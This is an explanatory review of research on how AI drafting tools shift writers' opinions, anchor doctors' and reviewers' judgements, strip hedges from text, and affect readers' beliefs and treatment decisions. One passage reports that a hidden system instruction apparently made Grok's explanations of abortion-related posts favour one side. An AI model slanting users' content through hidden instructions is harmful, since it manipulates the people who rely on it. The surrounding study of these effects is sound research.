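No writers took part in these rewriting tests, so the tests can't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate what might happen if many people published the rewrites. Each person's new opinion is a mixture of the opinion they started with and the ones they read:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' posts.

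Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, an AI edits every post, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network. If each edit keeps a share m of the author's position and replaces the rest with the AI's own, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of a single round of edits multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)].

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9. The shift grows because people absorb their neighbours' edited opinions, write new posts and have those edited too.

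In simulations on real social networks, in which 60% of users had an AI edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the effect of one round. That is an extreme case. In the simple version, the multiplier can't exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, where λ is the weight people give their own starting opinion, so reaching 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1. The simulations show how a small bias could spread, but they don't measure how far it has spread. They also assume that readers take an edited post as the author's real opinion and that the AI's edits never change.

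### A neutral stance can go with firm claims

Heavy users' essays were more often neutral, while most models that researchers have tested make individual claims sound more certain. These findings are compatible because a text's stance on a question (for, against or neutral) can change independently of how certain its individual claims sound.

| Stance on whether money brings happiness | Hedged claims | Firm claims |
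|---|---|---|
| For | "Money probably makes most people a little happier." | "Money makes people happier." |
| Neutral | "Money may ease some worries, but it might create others." | "Money eases worries about bills. It does not buy friendship." |

Suppose a writer believes the first sentence in the table and a model turns it into the last pair. The text is now more neutral, because it no longer answers the question, but also more certain, because both remaining claims are stated without hedging. A researcher who classified positions would say the writer had become less committed, while one who measured certainty would say the opposite, and both would be right about what they had measured.

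The same thing could happen in a medical note. A doctor thinks surgery is probably the better choice for a patient with a herniated disc. The draft reads, "Surgery relieves leg pain faster. Physiotherapy avoids the risks of an operation." A reader can't tell that the doctor preferred surgery, or that she had some doubt.

A neutral text isn't necessarily cautious either. A doctor who is certain that two treatments work equally well should write a neutral note without hedges. If the doctor can't decide between them, the note should say so explicitly, because a balanced list of advantages doesn't show that the doctor is undecided.

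AI drafting can make a text more certain without making it more neutral. Claude Haiku did this when it removed "perhaps" from a student's conclusion about self-driving cars. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested pushed posts towards one side. One likely reason is that a finished post already has a position to strengthen or weaken, whereas someone who asks for an essay on an open question may not have given the model one. Researchers have yet to measure stance and certainty in the same AI-drafted texts, so we don't know how often a draft loses both the writer's position and their doubts.

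### How far this applies to professionals

The assistants in the opinion experiments were deliberately and strongly slanted. A general-purpose model will usually lean less, and in different directions on different questions. But participants used the assistant once, while a professional may use the same one every day for years. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the shifts would fade or build up.

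Companies routinely add hidden instructions to the models they offer, so deliberate instructions are also less artificial than they may seem. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok explains other people's posts. They applied it to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. Grok's explanations backed the post's position an estimated 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion. When the researchers removed a single instruction, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A company that sells drafting software to hospitals or law firms could bias its suggestions as easily, perhaps without meaning to.

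The writers in these experiments were laypeople who took part for a small payment. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work and chose a topic on which people had mixed views, whether social media is good for society. A doctor, by contrast, has examined the patient, has relevant training and is responsible for the answer. Later evidence can also prove her wrong in a way that the social media question doesn't allow, as when a scan shows no herniated disc. These differences should make her harder to sway, but she may also be short of time, and the posts that people wrote fastest shifted most toward the AI's view.

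The surveys measured what people thought but not how sure they were. Someone could keep believing that a herniated disc is the most likely cause of a patient's pain while becoming much more confident about it, and such a survey would record no change. The person's writing might not show the change either. One participant in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit left an unqualified claim that social media is good for society, which showed none of the participant's doubt.

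One experiment varied how confident the AI's suggestions sounded. Participants wrote imaginary requests for promotion with either hesitant or self-assured suggestions. The researchers asked whether participants felt included, in control and like the owners of the text, but not whether the self-assured suggestions had made them more confident that they deserved the promotion. The experiment's abstract appears in a US government archive alongside the record of *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

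## Do professionals adopt the draft's judgement along with its wording?

Doctors sometimes seem to adopt a draft's judgement, but in ordinary use they ignore or rewrite most drafts. The clearest sign of adoption is that when six oncologists edited GPT-4's replies to patients' questions, the edited replies resembled the drafts more than the replies they had written unaided. Some scientists appear to let a model write whole peer reviews, in which case they may not have formed a judgement of their own.

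### How a draft could anchor an expert

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on a later judgement. Suppose a patient on chemotherapy writes that she has had a fever since the morning. A doctor who saw only this message might immediately think of a dangerous infection and tell her to come to hospital. If the doctor also sees a draft that recommends rest, fluids and a call if the fever lasts, she may instead check the draft for errors. Rest and fluids aren't wrong, so she might just add a line about infection and send a less urgent reply than she would have written herself.

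Lay people who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side similarly described switching from working out their own view to checking the assistant's. A doctor has expertise that they lacked, but it protects the patient only if the doctor thinks about the fever as well as the draft.

To detect anchoring, researchers need the expert's unaided answer, the draft and the edited answer. When the answers are numbers, the calculation is simple:

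pull of the draft = (edited − unaided) ÷ (draft − unaided).

Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, but the AI estimates 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%. The pull is 0.5 because the pathologist moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. A pull of 0 would mean that they ignored the AI, and 1 that they adopted its answer.

To tell whether a draft changed a doctor's judgement, researchers need the doctor's unaided answer, the draft's answer and the doctor's final answer. Comparisons of AI scribes' drafts with signed notes can't detect anchoring because they lack the unaided answer, and a doctor who left a sentence unchanged may have agreed with it all along. Without the draft's answer, researchers can't tell whether the doctor changed their mind because of the draft or because they thought about the case twice.

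*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded experts' first estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in samples, an AI's estimates, and the experts' final estimates. In a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the other two, the expert's first estimate had only slightly more weight than the AI's. The AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure.

A pathologist can be right to move towards the AI's answer. If the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different errors, the average of their estimates will usually be more accurate than either alone. Anchoring does harm when experts give a suggestion more weight than it deserves.

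The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists adopted the judgement suggested to them. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

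Those radiologists saw only a category, with no written reasoning. Fluent text might be more persuasive, but the review found no study that tested this directly. Written reasoning also gives the reader more to check, and a weak argument could make a doctor more wary.

### Six oncologists and GPT-4's drafts

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared oncologists' unaided replies to patient questions with GPT-4's drafts and the oncologists' edited versions, at a Boston hospital in 2023. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question, and an oncologist corrected them for realism. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were clinically acceptable. Two other physicians coded the replies for ten kinds of content, such as instructions to seek urgent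 care.

The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts in their overall mix of content, but they differed clearly from the unaided replies. Compared with the unaided replies, the drafts less often included instructions to come in or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. They more often included general education, self-care advice and a plan in case things got worse.

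The oncologists also agreed with each other more when they used the drafts. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.10 for the content of unaided replies and 0.52 for edited drafts. Patients might welcome more consistent answers, but oncologists who start from the same draft could all miss something that one of them would have noticed unaided.

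Chen and colleagues wrote that the results suggested anchoring, and that physicians might be adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. They did not show that patients would have received worse care. They also described a possible "best of both worlds" in which doctors do less work and patients get fuller, more consistent answers. The research group's summary, Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, describes the results a little more firmly as "pre-clinical evidence of anchoring".

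The instructions could explain part of the resemblance. The oncologists had to make each draft acceptable, which is less demanding than making it match what they would have written. A doctor may leave in three harmless sentences about drinking fluids to save typing, without changing her opinion of the case. This would also raise agreement between doctors, because they would leave in the same sentences.

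This explanation would be less convincing if a doctor had told a patient to come in and later approved a reply that didn't. The main comparison can't show how often that happened, because it totals each kind of content across all the replies. The study also had no group that edited a colleague's drafts. Doctors might stay just as close to those, which would mean the effect comes from starting with a draft rather than from AI.

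In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologists thought that the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one they thought it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it, and this is where the doctor's judgement mattered most. A doctor who corrected a wrong fact but accepted the level of urgency in the draft would have missed the main danger.

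#### Errors that doctors left in

Doctors do miss errors in AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed drafts for 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. For each of these drafts, at least 13 physicians missed the problem, and only one physician addressed all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

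This is strong evidence of poor checking but weaker evidence of anchoring, because the summary includes no unaided replies for comparison. A physician who doesn't add a missing warning to a draft might also have forgotten it in her own reply. A false statement left in the draft is stronger evidence of anchoring, since she probably wouldn't have written it herself.

### Doctors who reject or rewrite drafts

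Hospital professionals don't send most AI drafts with few changes, as they would if they adopted them passively. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 physicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each message, the physician saw a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page.

Physicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept at least 10% of the draft's wording. In the rest, the physician started from a blank page or replaced nearly all of the draft.

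The 10% figure depends on the measure of overlap. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used two, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1, which count shared words differently. Replies that kept under 10% of the draft by BLEU-1 had a typical ROUGE-1 overlap of 58%, compared with 16% for replies that started from a blank page. Some of the apparently discarded drafts may therefore have influenced the replies more than BLEU-1 suggests.

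Specialties differed widely:

| Specialty | Replies | Started from the draft | Of those, kept at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 27 | 100% | 41% |
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 63% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 95 | 93% | 43% |
| Rheumatology and immunology | 240 | 50% | 32% |
| Gastroenterology | 168 | 30% | 50% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 53% |

The orthopaedic physicians always started from the draft, but more than half the time they discarded almost all of it. Some of the numbers are small, and the oncology figures could reflect the habits of a few people. All the specialties also used the same prompts, which may have suited routine questions about an operation better than questions about cancer treatment.

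One published example shows a physician changing the advice as well as the wording. A patient asked about a stool test after a norovirus infection. The AI draft said that the virus can remain in the stool for three weeks and that it would be best to send the sample after that. The physician recommended waiting four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and wished the patient well.

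A rejected draft could still influence a reply, because the physicians could read it before choosing a blank page. But many may not have read it closely, as those who chose a blank page typically began writing 34 seconds after opening the message, compared with 53 or 54 seconds for those who started from the draft.

The Dutch results are limited evidence of whether physicians adopt a draft's medical judgement, because the hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did this to comply with European medical device rules, and they think it may have made the drafts less useful. The norovirus draft still came close to advice, but most drafts probably contained less judgement than those in the Boston simulation.

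Staff at an American hospital, NYU Langone Health, used drafts even less. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. When staff saw a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. They preferred short, readable and informative drafts, and physicians favoured a more neutral tone than support staff did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and also reports low uptake in live pilots, with edits to nearly every draft.

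These figures are evidence against the idea that doctors accept whatever a model writes, but they are less informative about the drafts that doctors keep. A doctor who already knows what she wants to say can easily reject a draft that differs. When she is tired or unsure, she may be more likely to keep the draft, and she is probably easier to anchor too. So even if doctors use few drafts, the ones they use could strongly influence their judgement.

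Low uptake may also reflect the quality of drafts in 2023 and 2024. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Drafts from the hospital software company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5, while those from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the higher-rated drafts to need less editing. As drafts improve, doctors will have good reason to accept more of them, and rejection rates from older systems will become a poorer guide to how carefully doctors check drafts.

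### How far drafts differ from doctors' own replies

Adopting a draft changes nothing if the doctor would have written the same thing. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested how often drafts match what the doctor would have written. They drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a US health system, using about 144,000 to train models and sets of 100 to 300 messages for the tests.

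The researchers used a program to estimate how a clinician would edit a model's draft, without observing any actual editing. The program matched the draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician had written. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an expected addition, and content found only in the draft counted as an expected deletion. The program agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time.

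In one test, paid clinicians wrote careful replies to 300 real messages. Drafts from three small models, with no special training or guidance, contained about 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only about 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. However, the drafts covered 74% of the clinicians' broad themes, such as explaining a result or planning the next step. The drafts therefore usually addressed the same themes as the clinicians but with different details.

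These figures probably overstate how much editing a doctor would do, because she might accept a good reply that differs from her own. Doctors also differ from one another, as the oncologists' kappa of 0.10 shows, so even a colleague's reply would score badly as a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend longer editing than writing, but it leaves measuring their editing time to future work.

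The models rarely asked the questions clinicians would have asked, which is the most important gap for anchoring. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug had constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who checked the draft only for mistakes might have let it through, since the advice about diet isn't obviously false.

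Seegmiller and colleagues had unaided replies and drafts, while the Dutch study had drafts and final replies, so neither study can measure anchoring on its own. Together they suggest that drafts often differ from what doctors would write, and that doctors often notice the difference.

### Peer reviews written by models

A peer review is meant to record an expert's judgement, so a model that writes one may supply the judgement as well as the words. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, Pangram's detection program had classed one review as human-written and one as AI-generated. They used GPT-4o to identify the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each review.

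Human reviews were 32% more likely than AI reviews to mention clarity as a strength, 58% more likely to mention it as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely than human reviews to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability (whether a method would work on larger problems). These are relative differences. Human reviews praised clarity about 17% of the time, so AI reviews would have praised it roughly 13% of the time.

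The AI reviews also gave higher scores, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gap. Its abstract says they scored papers "a full point higher" on average, while its results give averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 points, or about 7%.

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of similar papers submitted to ICLR 2024, in which only one had received an AI-assisted review. The AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by an estimated 3.1 percentage points on average and 4.9 points for borderline papers.

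#### Errors in detection

Nobody knows for certain which of the ICLR 2026 reviews a model wrote. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, ran two detectors on reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers and got very different results:

| Detector | AI-generated | Human, polished by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

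Sem-Detect compares a review's points with those in several AI reviews of the same paper, because models tend to raise the same points and people raise more unusual ones. If its figures are right, many of the reviews that Pangram's detector labelled AI-generated contain a person's own opinions in a model's words. But Sem-Detect is designed to avoid wrongly labelling reviews as fully AI-generated, so it misses some that are. In tests on models left out of its training data, it caught only about two thirds of fully AI-generated reviews, so the 5% figure is probably too low.

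Random detection errors would mix the two groups and make them look more alike than they are, so the true differences in criteria could be larger than the ones Abdulhai and colleagues found. Errors that aren't random could exaggerate the differences. If the detector treats words such as "scalability" as a sign of AI, it will put human reviews that discuss scalability in the AI group. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

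#### Altered or delegated judgement

Anchoring occurs when a reviewer reads the paper, forms a view and then changes it because of a draft. If she instead uploads the paper and submits whatever the model writes, she has delegated her judgement. Both would produce an AI-generated review with different criteria from a human one. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models are changing the criteria scientists use, but if most of the reviewers had delegated the task, the results would instead show which criteria models use when no person is judging the paper.

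The scores suggest that many reviewers did not delegate the whole review. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 of the same conference's papers without human help. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while the human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI-generated reviews that people submitted averaged 4.43. Many reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and had a model write the reasons. Different models or prompts could also explain the gap, so this is weak evidence.

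Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the human average ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for the AI average. This isn't a fair test of individual reviewers, because the human average usually combined more scores. ICLR papers had nearly four reviews each, and about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated. The people who decided which papers to accept had also read those reviews.

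The two papers disagree about ICLR's rules on AI use, which affect how to interpret the reviewers' behaviour. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews, which would give reviewers a strong reason to hide their use of AI and check the text carefully. Baumann and colleagues list it among the conferences that allowed reviewers to write with AI.

Having a model polish a review appears to preserve more of the reviewer's judgement than having it generate one. Duarte and colleagues had four models polish 3,065 human reviews written before ChatGPT. The polished reviews were about as different from AI-generated reviews of the same papers as the originals were, which suggests that the reviewers' own points survived. This was close to a best case, since the researchers instructed the models to keep every judgement and add nothing. Like other similarity scores, the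 comparison could also miss the removal of a hedge such as "perhaps".

A conference could ask reviewers to record a score and their main concerns before they open a drafting tool, to distinguish those who delegated their judgement from those whose judgement the draft altered. Reviewers who had nothing to record would have delegated it. For the others, comparing the first record with the submitted review would show how far the draft had changed their judgement.

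### Social work, policing and law

The results from patient messages may not apply to social workers, police officers and lawyers, who also sign texts that affect other people's lives. A doctor can check a drafted reply against the patient's message. A police officer may have to check part of a drafted report against her memory of an incident, and a fluent account could influence what she remembers as well as what she concludes. A lawyer can look up the cases that a drafted memo cites, but she could adopt its judgement of a client's chances without noticing.

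In social work, a small change of wording can add a judgement. If a social worker observed that a mother "looked tired and said little" and an AI draft describes the mother as "disengaged", the draft contains an assessment the social worker may never have made. The social worker might accept the word because it fits what she saw, and a colleague who later reads the file could treat it as her professional opinion.

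## Does a lost hedge change what readers believe and do?

In several experiments, people believed an AI's answer less, or were less willing to act on it, when it contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure", though the size of the effect varied widely. All of these experiments used answers presented as the AI's own, and readers may react differently to a report that a doctor has signed.

### What "likely" means to different readers

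The effect of deleting a hedge depends on what readers would have taken it to mean, and readers often disagree about that. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand words for probability and whether they prefer numbers. Across studies, the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. Individual answers must have varied at least as much.

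Readers can also interpret a word very differently from the writer. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Andreadis and colleagues pooled the studies and found that people took "rare" to mean about 10% on average, a hundred times the upper limit.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to interpret a phrase about probability fairly consistently, but that people differ from one another. One reader might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Some research suggests that even one person's interpretation varies with context. For example, people may assign a higher probability to a phrase when it describes a common event.

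The review by Andreadis and colleagues excluded health professionals, so its figures apply better to patients than to a doctor reading a colleague's referral. Doctors' phrases are also imprecise, as the researchers who studied radiologists' calibration recognised.

Still, readers seem to agree roughly on which phrases are stronger. "Very likely" averaged 84% in the pooled studies, far above "rare". *Verbal probabilities* compared people's interpretations of seven common phrases with a standard that US intelligence agencies use. The interpretations matched the standard reasonably well, almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely".

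A hedge therefore carries real but imprecise information. If a model changes "possibly COPD" to "may be COPD", the change probably matters less than the difference in how two people interpret the same phrase. Many of the slight changes Belem and colleagues recorded may be like this. Deleting "possibly" is more serious, because nearly every reader would take "COPD" as a stronger claim than "possibly COPD". Replacing a hedge can do as much damage if the two phrases differ greatly in meaning, as when "possibly" becomes "very likely".

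Numbers would remove much of the ambiguity, and most people preferred them, alone or alongside words, in 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues found. However, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive numerical estimates are often overconfident. A radiologist who writes "30%" makes her opinion clearer, but she may still be wrong about the probability.

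### Hedged and confident answers from an AI

Some experiments show people only the opening of an AI's answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a question such as "What is the capital of Malawi?" and the start of a reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. In English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, people relied more on strongly worded openings than on weak or moderate ones.

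Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues earlier measured how often people relied on an answer when it opened with a particular phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Wording probably can't produce differences much larger than these, because people had little else to judge the answer by.

#### Medical questions with a hedge added

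Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a more realistic test. They had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet throughout. Most participants also saw an AI's answer with its sources, taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four.

One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The answers were otherwise identical.

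People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time, and 63.9% of their answers were correct. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often (74.8%) and were right more often (72.8%). The group that saw impersonal hedges fell in between on both measures, and its differences from the group without hedges were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, but another of their comparisons suggests the opposite. Agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones in the impersonal group, but only from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group, a drop that could be due to chance. The impersonal result is more relevant to professional writing, where most hedges are words such as "possibly" and "may".

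The rankings may conflict because "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system. The first-person group was right on 73.6% of questions even when the AI's answer had no hedge, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. If the same happens with reports, a reader who sees some of a doctor's hedges may stay cautious even where a model has deleted one.

#### Saying how sure the model is

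Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o was correct. Some participants saw the model's usual explanation, and others saw a version that gave the model's confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

People's confidence rose clearly at each step for all three models. Part of the rise may have come from the content, because the "not sure" versions often included reasons for doubt. Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

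The models' usual explanations gave people little help in judging which answers were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, people would have rated the correct one as more likely to be right only about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer in about 75% to 78% of such pairs.

To estimate the effect of matching the wording to those probabilities, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the two matched. People's confidence was better calibrated in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. An accurate hedge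 may be more useful to a doctor than to these participants, because a doctor who reads "possibly COPD" can order a breathing test.

#### The closest test of a lost hedge

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared hedged, plain and emphatic versions of the same AI responses. In the study, 304 American adults rated 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0% to 100%. They then read an AI's response and moved the slider again. A model had written each response plainly, then produced one version with hedges such as "It is not clear" and another with boosters such as "undoubtedly".

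The researchers measured the change in belief as

belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before),

where a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. A positive shift therefore means that the person moved towards the AI's position.

| Wording | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Plain | 15.6 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 |

The best available estimate is that deleting a hedge raises belief by about five points, the difference between the hedged and plain versions. Emphatic wording did not raise belief further. Plain wording also made people more likely to change sides than hedged wording did, while emphatic wording did not do so significantly. A rewrite that drops "possibly" may therefore persuade readers at least as well as one that adds "definitely".

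Wording mattered more to people who began with weak opinions. A lost hedge may affect a doctor who has no firm view of a case more than it affects one who has already made up her mind.

#### From one reading to a settled belief

Wu and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after each response, so their results can't show whether the changes lasted. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a theory of how a lasting change could come about. They describe three conditions under which a person has handed the work of forming a belief to an AI:

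- The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
- The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- The belief persists and guides later decisions.

A doctor could meet all three if she reads "COPD" in a paraphrased report, starts treatment and lists COPD in the patient's history. Guingrich and colleagues add that a settled belief can change related ones. The doctor might later attribute new breathlessness to COPD when a heart problem is causing it.

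Belem and colleagues cite this paper, together with the experiment by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that confident AI text changes beliefs more. But the paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so we can't learn from it how often such a chain of events happens.

#### The reader of a signed report

None of the experiments tested text that a person had written and a model had redrafted. Participants knew they were reading an AI's answer, so they could take a hedge such as "I'm not sure" as a sign that the AI was unreliable. In Kim and colleagues' study, 20.7% of people who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones.

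Readers of a signed report would normally take "possibly COPD" as a doctor's judgement about the patient. If they trust doctors more than AI systems, a missing hedge could change their beliefs more than these experiments suggest. It could also change their beliefs less, if the readers are colleagues who know that radiologists hedge out of habit.

### When a hedge makes things worse for the reader

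A hedge can make people less likely to accept an answer, whether the answer is correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly in the study by Kim and colleagues.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal | 94.8 | 83.1 | 32.8 | 48.0 |

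Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. The hedges helped overall because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same effects would have lowered accuracy by about nine points:

0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7 ≈ −9.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers placed the hedges at random. A good doctor hedges mostly when she has reason to doubt, so her hedges should mislead readers less often than random ones. But if a doctor hedges every statement, perhaps for legal protection, her hedges do little to help readers tell strong findings from weak ones.

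Some hedges obscure a clear finding. Suppose an X-ray clearly shows a broken wrist, but the report says the appearance "may possibly suggest a fracture". A busy doctor might wait for another scan. Deleting "may" and "possibly" would make the report more accurate and could get the patient a cast sooner.

#### How patients react to a doctor's doubt

Patients may also take a hedge as a sign of incompetence. Zhou and colleagues' study of AI scribes cites research in which patients mistook poorly explained uncertainty for indecision or bad care, as well as evidence that a clear and sympathetic explanation can strengthen trust. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that no way of expressing doubt had entirely good or entirely bad effects on patients.

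Participants in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* reacted differently to videos of a consultation. One found the doctor "more honest" for using words such as "likely". A few thought that expressing doubt made the doctor seem less confident. One of these few objected to the offer of a further test if the patient came back, and deleting "likely" from the doctor's account would not have resolved that objection.

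Some participants thought patients would be more likely to follow advice about when to return if the doctor was open about the uncertainty. Others felt able to return after watching the more confident version. These predictions don't show whether patients would actually come back.

In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, some doctors said that openness about uncertainty builds trust, while others feared that it would make patients doubt their competence. One saw no point in telling a patient that a clear CT scan could have missed something, because the patient would only go home worried.

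Much of the evidence on patients relies on what people expect to feel. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes a British survey by Ogden and colleagues in which doctors and patients rated how 14 expressions of uncertainty would affect patients' confidence. None of them were reacting to a real diagnosis. The research also mostly concerns what doctors say in person, where a patient can ask what "possibly" means. An unexplained hedge may worry patients more when they read it in an online note and can't ask about it.

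A doctor can leave technical hedges out of a letter to a patient and still explain the doubt in plain words, but she should keep them in the record that another doctor will use to choose a treatment.

### When a lost hedge would change a treatment

A change in belief matters most when it leads to a different decision. Suppose a treatment gives a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does harm H to one who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when

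p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (B + H).

If the harm is one and a half times the benefit, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Suppose a doctor takes "possibly" to mean 30% and an unhedged diagnosis to mean 90%. The table shows what she would expect from treating 100 such patients, counting the benefit to one patient with the disease as 1 unit.

| Wording in the report | Probability she infers | Expected result of treating 100 patients | Decision |
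|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" has the disease | 30% | 30 − (70 × 1.5) = −75 | Don't treat |
| Has the disease | 90% | 90 − (10 × 1.5) = +75 | Treat |

If the true rate is 30%, deleting "possibly" leads her to treat 70 people who don't have the disease. The result is a loss of 75 units instead of the gain of 75 she expected.

The same deletion would not change every doctor's decision. A doctor who takes "possibly" to mean a 65% chance would treat the patients with or without the hedge. A sceptical doctor who takes even an unhedged diagnosis to mean a 55% chance would wait for more evidence before treating anyone. Changing "possibly" to "may" would also make no difference to treatment if it only raised a doctor's estimate from 30% to 35%.

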